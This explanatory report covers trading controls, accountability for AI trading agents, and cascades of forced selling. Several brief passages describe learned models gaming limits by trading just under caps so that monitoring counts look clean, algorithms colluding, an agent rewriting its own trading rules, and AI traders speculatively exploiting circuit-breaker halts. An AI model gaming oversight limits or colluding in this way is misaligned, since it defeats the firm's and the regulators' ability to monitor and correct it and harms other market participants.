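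*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker to set credit or capital thresholds in advance and reject any order that would exceed them. The thresholds apply to the total for each customer and for the broker itself. If a customer has a threshold of $20 million and has used $19.9 million of it, the broker must reject an order for another $200,000, even if it looks ordinary. The broker must also reject orders that exceed its price or size limits or look like duplicates.

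The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". A hedge fund that trades through the broker cannot set the broker's financial limits, and neither can the company that supplied the fund's model. The broker may assign some regulatory checks by written contract to a customer that is also a registered broker, but remains responsible for the whole system.

| Requirement | Where it applies | Kind of control |
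|---|---|---|
| Price and size limits | EU, UK, US | Simple classifier, mostly on single orders |
| Credit or capital thresholds | US, with similar risk limits in the EU and UK | Simple classifier on a running total |
| Message limit | EU, UK | Simple classifier on a count |
| Check for duplicate orders | US | Simple classifier |
| Execution throttle | EU, UK | Simple classifier, then escalation to designated staff |
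| Release of a blocked order | EU, UK | Escalation to risk management and a designated individual |
| Alert within five seconds | EU, UK | Surveillance, then escalation |
| Kill switch | EU, UK | Emergency control for the firm to use |
| Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | US | Surveillance |

The US rule has no procedure for releasing a blocked order. Firms can raise the threshold, but this may be riskier because the higher threshold also applies to every later order. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of its 2026 report, criticises firms that changed thresholds during the day without approval or a recorded reason, or did not make sure that temporary increases ended. If a trader doubles the volume cap to 20% to serve one large buyer and nobody resets it, the next day the model can sell twice as fast as the firm intended.

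The main requirements have changed little. Better Regulation's *Article 15 Pre-trade controls on order entry* lists no known changes to the version of the EU checks in force since 3 January 2018, and ESMA was still using the same list of checks in 2026. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU, with the same checks. The National Law Review reports that the FCA made technical changes related to algorithmic trading in 2025. The FCA has also proposed moving rules for trading venues into its handbook, with a final policy expected in the first half of 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*. In the US, FINRA still based the findings in its 2026 report on pre-set thresholds under the broker's direct and exclusive control.

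### ESMA on learned models and human intervention

Neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the EU law behind it, specifically addresses AI. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (26 February 2026) explains how the EU regulator expects firms and national supervisors to apply the existing rules to AI.

According to ESMA, the rules on algorithmic trading apply if a model sets the size, price or timing of an order, even if a trader authorises each order. They don't apply to a program that only identifies trading opportunities, provided that no algorithm then carries out the trade. A firm that uses a learned forecast to guide a VWAP program is therefore covered, even though the learned model never places an order.

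ESMA also notes that some firms feed signals from reinforcement learning, neural networks and generative AI into conventional trading programs, often without human intervention. It expects these firms to consider the full range of signals when they set their limits. For the $20 million sale, this would mean considering what the VWAP program does both on a typical day and when the model forecasts ten times the usual volume.

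A firm must test an algorithm again after a material change, and ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retrains its selling model every night, and each retraining raises the model's usual pace by 0.1 percentage points of market volume. After 50 nights the pace has risen from 5% to 10%, although no single night's change looked important. The firm would notice this sooner if it compared each new version with the last fully tested one, not just with the previous night's.

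ESMA's most demanding expectation is that trading algorithms should be explainable. It bases this on the rule that compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. Staff could have that understanding if they knew the model's inputs, score and limits, but ESMA also wants firms to explain how AI affects the algorithm's decisions. A full explanation may be impossible for a neural network, and as Hall pointed out, a simplified one only approximates the network. The briefing does not set a standard for how accurate the explanation must be.

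ESMA does not consider a block hard if the trading desk can lift it. Changing a hard limit requires a review that involves risk management and compliance. A trader may override a soft block. ESMA recommends making this take some effort, such as entering the order's details again, whereas Citigroup's trader could dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click.

ESMA would also like firms to code hard limits into the algorithm where possible. A firm that does this still needs a separate check in case the code is faulty.

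ESMA says firms should count how often each limit triggers and use the counts when they revise the limits. These counts can be misleading for a machine-learning model, because it may learn to trade exactly at the cap and never trigger it. A count of zero would then make the limit look loose.

### What supervisors found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest RTS 6 self-assessment and supporting documents, requested further data and met the firms to look at specific areas. It found all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these controls on an internal server, so an order that breached them could not leave the firm.

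The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls:

- Some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned the pre-trade and post-trade controls.
- Some compliance staff had a weak grasp of how the controls worked, and could do little to challenge the traders.
- Some firms tested their algorithms in simulations that lacked sophistication or covered too few market conditions.
- Some firms that used third-party algorithms did not understand well how the supplier had developed them.
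- In some cases, a few people had to deal with a large volume of market abuse alerts.

The finding about third-party algorithms may matter more as firms buy learned models, since a buyer might not know what data or score the supplier used to train them. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA gave every firm individual feedback and asked two of them for attestations, which are formal confirmations from a firm to its supervisor.

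The review is modest evidence that the controls work, because it covered only ten firms and the FCA relied heavily on their own written accounts. The FCA does not report sending faulty orders to see whether the controls would stop them. Citigroup also had many controls on paper before its trader entered the mistaken basket.

Supervisors elsewhere have found similar problems. ESMA's briefing draws on a 2024 exercise that EU supervisors carried out after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. They found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that practices differed and were not always robust. FINRA describes more specific problems but does not report how many firms had each one. Some firms set thresholds that were unreasonable for their business or could not show why they had chosen them. Others looked at each control system separately, so a firm might allow 1,000 messages a minute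 through each of five connections and not notice that one customer was sending 5,000 in total.

FINRA also found firms that exempted certain order types from their price checks. Knight Capital's price cap similarly did not cover the orders that set off the faulty trading. Firms have good reason to test exceptions as thoroughly as the rules, because an exception that looks reasonable can leave out the orders that go wrong.

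### Who answers in wholesale markets

In wholesale markets, the regulated firm is responsible for its algorithms, and under RTS 6 it remains fully responsible when it buys or outsources the software. ESMA says that if one firm's algorithm creates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm is responsible for complying with RTS 6. If both firms trade algorithmically, both are subject to the rules. If the model's supplier is outside the EU and has no EU authorisation, the EU firm alone is responsible.

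So in the case of the $20 million sale, the firm could not defend itself by showing that a supplier had trained the model badly. It might recover money from the supplier under their contract, but it would still have to answer to the regulator. ESMA therefore expects the contract to let the firm suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent.

A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a market must run its own pre-trade checks on their orders, separate from any that the clients run. If a client is not an authorised investment firm, the provider is solely responsible for the client's compliance.

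Individuals within the firm also have duties. In the EU and the UK, a person designated by senior management must authorise each new execution algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must record who made a material change and who approved it, and senior management must approve the annual validation report. In the US, the broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule, which makes it hard for the chief executive to deny responsibility for them. But the rule requires the controls to be "reasonably designed", so the certificate does not guarantee that they will stop every bad order.

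These duties create a record of who decided what, which helps a regulator after a failure. In the Knight and Citigroup cases, regulators penalized the firms. The rules are also meant to ensure that someone other than the trader can object. ESMA doesn't consider the head of a trading desk independent enough to oversee that desk's traders. It doesn't accept the IT department in this role either, because IT staff lack the powers and tools to challenge a trader.

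### Who answers when a customer's agent trades

In 2026, the consumer comparison site Finder examined the disclosures of five US retail brokers that allow AI agents. It found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

| Platform | What the terms make the customer responsible for | Built-in limits |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | All trades by the agent, which Robinhood does not control, supervise or audit | Separate account, notification of each trade, customer can disconnect the agent |
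| Public | Whether the strategy is suitable, and checking the instructions before activation | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi, through Composer | The final decision on every trade | Customer sets the trading rules in advance and can test them on past data |
| Coinbase for Agents | All of the customer's trading activity | Separate sub-account, caps on capital and trade size, list of permitted assets |
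| Webull | Checking orders and monitoring positions | No separate account described |

The limits differ more than the terms do. If a customer has $20,000 at a broker and wants an agent to trade with $2,000 of it, a separate account caps the loss from a faulty agent at $2,000, provided the agent cannot borrow. An agent connected to the main account could access all $20,000. Coinbase's agent product comes closest to the guardrail for the $20 million sale, because the customer can limit both the size of each trade and the total. Public requires the customer to approve an agent once, which is a much weaker check because the customer agrees to a plan without seeing the trades it will lead to.

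Coinbase also offers an adviser product that needs the customer's approval before each action. Coinbase is registered as a fiduciary for this product, so it must act in the customer's interest, but its terms still leave the customer responsible for the trading.

According to Finder, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer if a broker fails and assets are missing. It does not cover losses from a bad trade at a solvent broker, whether a person or an agent made the trade.

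A broker's terms can assign losses to the customer, but the broker keeps its duties under US law. A broker with market access still has to reject orders that exceed its credit, price or size limits. But those limits are unlikely to protect a customer from a poor decision. If an agent spends the customer's entire $2,000 on one falling stock, the order may still pass because it is correctly priced, small and fully funded.

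In June, the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is accountable when an AI agent makes the decision, and whether a broker still has its obligations when a third party's AI places the trade. When Finder published its comparison, it had seen no report of a public reply from the SEC.

In a trading firm, someone independent of the trader has to oversee the algorithm. At a retail broker, the customer typically chooses the agent, sets its limits and decides whether to override them. A customer who gets excited about a stock can raise those limits. A broker could help by delaying any increase until the next day, while letting customers lower the limits immediately.

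### Whether technology-neutral rules are enough

Regulators have long held that rules should apply to an activity regardless of the technology. In *Composing the future* (Holland, 2025), Dominic Holland, the FCA's director of market oversight, described the regulator as "technology-agnostic" and focused on outcomes, governance and resilience. He argued that AI amplifies existing risks but does not introduce new ones, and that the firm must be responsible for a model's behaviour. He also called a human in the loop essential.

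Seven months later, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, was less confident. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, she warned that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She thought it unrealistic to rely on a person for every action an agent takes, and suggested that governance and accountability frameworks may need to become more sophisticated. She was discussing payments and shopping agents as well as trading. She did not conclude that the current rules had failed, and noted that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

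The technology-neutral view is convincing for limits on orders, because a maximum order size applies in the same way whether a neural network or a human trader chose the size of the order. The wholesale rules also do not require a person to approve every order, so Breeden's point about the human in the loop is a weak objection to them. Under RTS 6, people set limits, monitor the trading and decide on exceptions, which remains feasible at 20 orders a second.

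The rules on testing and approval fit autonomous agents less well because they were written for programs that stay the same until somebody changes them. AllPath, Zhang's personal trading agent, made 56 changes to its own trading rules in five weeks. If a regulated firm ran such an agent and each change counted as substantial, a designated person would have to authorise all 56. The firm could avoid this by treating the changes as minor, but ESMA describes the risk that small changes add up. It might be better to approve a range within which the agent may change its rules, and to require new testing and authorisation for changes outside that range.

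Making each firm responsible for its own algorithm also does little about harm that comes from the combined behaviour of several firms' algorithms. If several learning algorithms settle into the collusion that Dou and colleagues simulated, every firm could still pass its annual self-assessment. Breeden raised a related concern about agents that respond in the same way to the same trigger. She argued that regulators now have to ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain the agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

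According to ESMA's briefing, the EU's AI Act does not currently classify algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, so the Act's strictest obligations do not apply to it, although the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

International work is at an early stage. On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. Breeden cited it as an example of the cooperation she thinks regulators should build before a crisis. The consultation creates no duties for trading firms. National regulators would have to adopt any resulting practices before these could change who must approve an agent's trades or who answers for its mistakes.

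## When many firms' limits act at the same time

A loss limit works only if the firm can sell at close to the price that triggered the limit. This may be impossible when other firms hold the same stock under similar limits. The first forced sale lowers the price, which can push a second firm over its limit and force another sale. This can happen even when every firm follows its own rules and the regulator's.

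### A cascade with three firms

Suppose three firms bought the same stock at $40. Each firm's guardrail sells the whole holding at once when the loss reaches a set amount, and every 100,000 shares sold in a hurry lower the price by 20 cents. (The numbers are invented.)

| Firm | Shares held | Loss limit | Price that triggers the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 | $400,000 | $39.00 |
| B | 500,000 | $800,000 | $38.40 |
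| C | 600,000 | $1,500,000 | $37.50 |

Bad news lowers the price by 2.5% to $39.00. Firm A sells, which lowers the price to $38.20. That is below firm B's trigger, so B sells and the price drops to $37.20. This triggers firm C's limit, and C's sale lowers the price to $36.00. The stock has now fallen by 10%, and forced selling caused three quarters of the fall.

If each firm sells at the average of the prices before and after its sale, A loses $560,000, B $1.15 million and C $2.04 million. Each loses at least 36% more than its limit was supposed to allow. If none of them had sold, the news would have cost them $1.5 million in total instead of $3.75 million. The price may well return to $39 once the selling stops, but the firms will no longer own the shares.

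The cascade is sensitive to small changes. If A had sold only half its shares at first, the price would have stopped falling at $38.60, and neither B nor C would have had to sell.

### August 2007

Something similar probably happened to quantitative hedge funds, which pick stocks by computer, in the week of 6 August 2007. Many of these funds hedged against a fall in the whole market with short positions as large as their holdings. Several lost large sums within days, although the S&P 500 rose over the week.

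Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT couldn't see the funds' holdings, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind, which buys stocks that have recently done badly and sells short those that have done well. They also calculated the returns for a fund with $8 of long and short positions for each dollar of its own money.

| Date | Return before extra borrowing | Return with $8 of positions per dollar |
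|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Khandani and Lo concluded that one or more large portfolios had probably been sold off quickly, perhaps to raise cash for losses elsewhere. The selling caused losses at other funds with similar holdings, and some of them then hit their stop-loss or borrowing limits and sold as well. The rebound on 10 August fits this account, since prices would recover once the forced selling ended.

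A limit could also cost a fund money by closing its positions before the rebound. In the simulation, a fund that kept its positions all week lost about 7%, while one whose limit closed everything on the evening of 9 August lost about 25%.

The explanation remains a hypothesis because it rests on simulated returns. Nobody has established from this evidence who sold first, or how much of the later selling came from automatic limits rather than lenders' demands or nervous managers. In a later study using transaction data, Khandani and Lo also found signs that market makers temporarily withdrew, starting on 8 August. So even a fund with well-chosen limits might have found too few buyers.

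### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash is better documented, in a joint report by the SEC and the US futures regulator, the CFTC, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its selling algorithm targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

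High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon were passing them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster, although few buyers were keeping the contracts. In the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28, the futures price fell by more than 5%.

The exchange's system then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. It is designed to do this when stop-loss orders are about to trigger one another, as in the example of the three firms. During the pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

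Automatic limits made things worse in individual stocks. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after an unusually large price move so that staff could check what was happening. This was sensible for each firm, but together the pauses removed a large share of the bids. The only bids left for some sell orders were placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to trade on. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values moments earlier, including some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

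Like the algorithm's 9% target, the volume rule for the $20 million sale allows more selling as trading increases, because it caps the model at 10% of recent volume. If panic raised trading in the stock tenfold, the cap would rise from about 12,800 shares in five minutes to about 128,000. The model could then sell 380,000 shares in 15 minutes without breaching the rule. The firm should add a fixed maximum, such as 20,000 shares in any five minutes.

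The cause of the crash is still disputed. The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected that the fund's orders were only a small part of the trading. A 2017 study of the futures market by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders had not changed their pattern of trading when prices fell, which suggests that they did not suddenly start trading against the market. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in the US to charges that included spoofing in these futures, but it is unclear how much he contributed to the crash.

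It is also unclear how much the five-second pause helped. Its timing suggests that it did, but nobody can know what would have happened without it, and the worst trades in individual stocks came after it. Unlike the firms' own pauses, it stopped buyers and sellers of the futures at the same moment, so no order could reach an empty book.

### Circuit breakers and the magnet effect

A circuit breaker applies the same idea to a whole market. In the US, trading in all stocks stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again if it falls 13%, except late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% threshold triggered halts on four days in March 2020. Brunnermeier thinks circuit breakers have proved useful against flash crashes because they give people time to work out what has happened and slower investors time to step in as buyers.

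The main objection is the magnet effect. Suppose trading in a $40 stock will stop for the day if it falls 7%, to $37.20. At $37.60, a fund that needs to sell by the close may sell immediately, before it loses the chance. If many funds do this, their orders push the price to the threshold and cause the halt they feared. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely in this way.

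On 4 January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes when a main share index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7%. The market hit both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour in total. The authorities then suspended the rule. The second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first, so traders had good reason to rush to sell as soon as the first halt ended. But the market might have fallen anyway, so the episode cannot show how much of the selling the rule caused.

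Studies of many price moves give mixed results. In 2003, Cho and colleagues examined the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which capped a stock's daily moves at 7%, and found that prices clearly accelerated as they approached the upper limit. The evidence for the lower limit was weak. In 2007, David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no such magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where a stock that reached its limit went into a short auction. A plausible explanation is that traders fear being locked in for the rest of the day much more than waiting a few minutes. The two markets differed in other ways, but the results support using short halts and widely spaced thresholds.

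None of this evidence comes from markets dominated by learned models. Brunnermeier argues that AI traders would treat a halt as another rule to exploit. They might strengthen the magnet effect, trigger a halt to freeze out rivals, or take positions before the auction that reopens trading. He gives no example of a model that has done any of this, but a firm could look for this behaviour by adding a circuit breaker to its simulated market.

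### Whether learned models will sell together

Hall worried that learned models would make markets more correlated. Each human trader can absorb only some of the available information, so traders tend to notice different things and disagree. If firms settle on one best way to build a trading model and can feed it all the readable data, investors will have little reason to fund anything different. As more money follows the same strategy, each firm needs to borrow more to keep up its returns. This had happened before August 2007. The strategy Khandani and Lo simulated earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007.

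Models that make different predictions can still act alike if their owners use similar risk-management and stop-loss practices, and Hall cited flash crashes as a worrying precedent. He was most concerned that this behaviour would spread from high-frequency market makers to algorithms with much larger positions. Limits that are safe for each firm may therefore be unsafe for the market. This does not contradict Hall's call for stop limits, since a firm that fails without them may also have to dump its holdings.

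Hall called the prediction of higher correlation an intuition and thought that new models might increase diversity at first. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, provide some evidence against the prediction. They repeated classic herding experiments, using language models in place of people. The models made more rational decisions than people had and relied mainly on their private information instead of following the market.

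This is reassuring about the models' judgement, but we can learn little from it about their limits. In the three-firm example, all three models could correctly conclude that the stock was cheap at $37, and their limits would still trigger a sale.

### Simulated runs on a fund

The type of model may matter as well. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ex Machina*, compared reinforcement learning with a language model in a simulated run on a mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 must decide whether to withdraw. Withdrawing pays 1 for certain. Staying pays

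2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments on a scale from 0 to 1, and *W* is the number of investors who withdraw. The factor of 1.25 means that the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets to pay out $1, and the investors who stay bear the cost.

At θ = 0.55, staying pays 1.10 if nobody else withdraws but only 0.72 if the other 29 investors do, so the best choice depends on what the others do. An investor should withdraw when θ is below 0.5 and stay when it is above about 0.77, regardless of what the others do.

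The researchers ran 25 rounds of training with 30 Q-learning algorithms, the type that Dou and colleagues used in their study of collusion. Each round had 500,000 episodes. In the other half of the experiment, they gave a written description of the fund to 30 copies of a DeepSeek model, and each copy made one decision. They repeated this three times.

| Setting | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
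|---|---|---|
| No default risk, θ known | All withdraw below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Split between 0.5 and 0.77 |
| Fund may default and pay nothing, with the same average return | All withdraw at many values where staying is better, even above 0.77 | Almost unchanged |
| No default risk, each investor sees a noisy estimate of θ | More withdrawals than theory predicts when the noise is large | Close to the theory |

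The default risk should have made no difference to investors who care only about average returns. At θ = 0.8, for example, the fund pays 2 with 80% probability and nothing otherwise, so staying earns 1.6 on average if nobody withdraws. But each default lowers a Q-learning investor's estimate of the return from staying by 10%. Five defaults in a row would reduce the estimate from 1.6 to about 0.94, which is less than the certain payment of 1 from withdrawing, so the investor would withdraw.

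The mistake lasts for the same reason as the "artificial stupidity" that Dou and colleagues found. In their market, that caution raised the traders' profits, but here it costs the investors money. The investors also make the mistake together, because a default affects everyone who stayed in the fund.

In a further test, investors still received 0.75 after a default, and the average return was unchanged. The point at which they switched from withdrawing to staying moved down by about 0.2, to below 0.77. A lower learning rate only delayed the rush to withdraw. Large, rare losses in training may teach a model to sell too readily, even before any limit forces it to sell.

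The language models had the opposite problem. Given identical instructions, some predicted that the others would stay and some predicted that they would withdraw. This makes a run by all of them less likely but also makes their combined behaviour hard to predict. They all used the same method when each received a slightly different estimate of θ, because each could then infer that the others would withdraw below some threshold. At θ = 0.55, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed.

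The simulated fund has no stock price and no loss limits, so the experiment does not directly test a cascade of forced sales. It also uses only one language model and does not mix the two kinds of investor. The researchers recommend that regulators collect data on the types of AI that firms use. A later summary, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), also suggests circuit breakers, which work whatever type of model is selling.

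### A kill switch for the whole market

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need a new guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for research, along with whether AI agents could be given objectives that include the public interest.

According to *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said on 1 April that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system, but warned that the risk could grow quickly. In the same month, Breeden told Parliament that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off.

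Some of this work is taking place in *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, an organisation owned by central banks), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It places language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know how the models respond to constraints and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. According to a BIS outline, they will also study behaviour under stress and test interventions. In late August, BIS still listed the project as ongoing and gave no results on its page, so the project has not yet answered Breeden's question.

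Brunnermeier doubts that a market-wide kill switch would work. A firm's own kill switch can leave it with half-finished hedges, and a market-wide switch would do this to many firms at once. They could then face demands for more collateral than they could raise. The switch would also stop the algorithmic market makers that supply most of the liquidity, so anyone who still needed to sell would find few buyers. He argues that if markets come to depend on AI traders, the authorities may be unable to use the switch at all, because people could not take over the trading.

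The strength of this objection depends on what the switch stops. If it stops only AI programs, sell orders could arrive after many automated buyers have left, as happened in US stocks on 6 May 2010. A switch that stops everyone avoids this problem but is essentially a circuit breaker, and firms still can't repair their hedges until trading resumes. A selective switch also has to identify AI orders, and it isn't obvious whether it should stop a hand-written program that follows a learned forecast.

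As an alternative, Brunnermeier proposes separate trading venues, which he compares to watertight compartments in a ship. One would handle slow and simple orders, and the other would handle fast trading dominated by AI. If the fast venue failed, people could keep trading on the slow one, and the authorities could let essential business move there. This would make a kill switch a more credible threat. The slow venue would also preserve human trading skills.

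Splitting trading between the two venues lowers liquidity in normal times. Suppose that of the 10 million shares of the $40 stock traded each day, 8 million traded on the fast venue and 2 million on the slow one. A sale of 500,000 shares would be 5% of trading in a single market but 25% of trading on the slow venue, so it would probably move the price much more there. Brunnermeier accepts this loss of efficiency in order to contain a crisis, but does not estimate how large the loss would be.

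Separation may also be incomplete. In 2010, traders who profit from price differences bought the falling futures and sold shares, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market. They would do the same between a fast and a slow venue unless the authorities could close the connection in a crisis. Closing it, however, could leave the same stock with two very different prices.

### Whether firms should vary their limits

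A simpler idea is for firms to choose different thresholds so that they do not all sell at once. This helps only if the gaps between the thresholds are larger than the price falls that the forced sales cause. The three firms in the example already had different thresholds, and the price ended at $36.00. It would have ended at the same price if all three had set the limit at a loss of $1 a share and sold together at $39.00.

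Suppose firm B raises its loss limit from $800,000 to $1 million, which lowers its trigger price to $38.00. When A's sale takes the price to $38.20, B keeps its shares and the cascade ends. With all shares valued at $38.20, B is $250,000 better off than under its old limit and C is $960,000 better off, so B gets only about a fifth of their combined benefit.

B also bears the whole cost of its wider limit when a fall is justified. If the company is worth only $36 a share, B sells at a price 40 cents lower and loses another $200,000. B can't tell beforehand whether a fall will be justified, and it doesn't know A's threshold. Its risk managers would struggle to defend the wider limit on the grounds that it mostly protects a competitor.

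B might prefer a tighter limit. If it sold at $39.10, just before A, it would lose $700,000 instead of the $1.15 million it loses in the cascade. A would then have the same reason to tighten its limit and sell before B. If both kept doing this, their limits would become so tight that an ordinary bad morning could start the forced selling.

It is easier to persuade a firm to change what happens after a breach. Selling in stages gives buyers time to arrive, so it usually lowers the firm's own trading costs as well as the harm to others. But the firm holds some of the shares for longer, which lenders may not allow if a fund has borrowed heavily.

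Regulators are better placed to deal with the thresholds, since they can ask every large firm for its limits and automatic responses. They could then simulate a fall of 3% or 5% and see which sales would trigger others. The Bank of England already runs stress exercises over several rounds, in which firms respond as they learn what others have done. If such an exercise found that many firms would sell the same stocks after the same fall, the regulator could ask some of them to sell more slowly or widen their limits, without revealing any firm's thresholds to its competitors.
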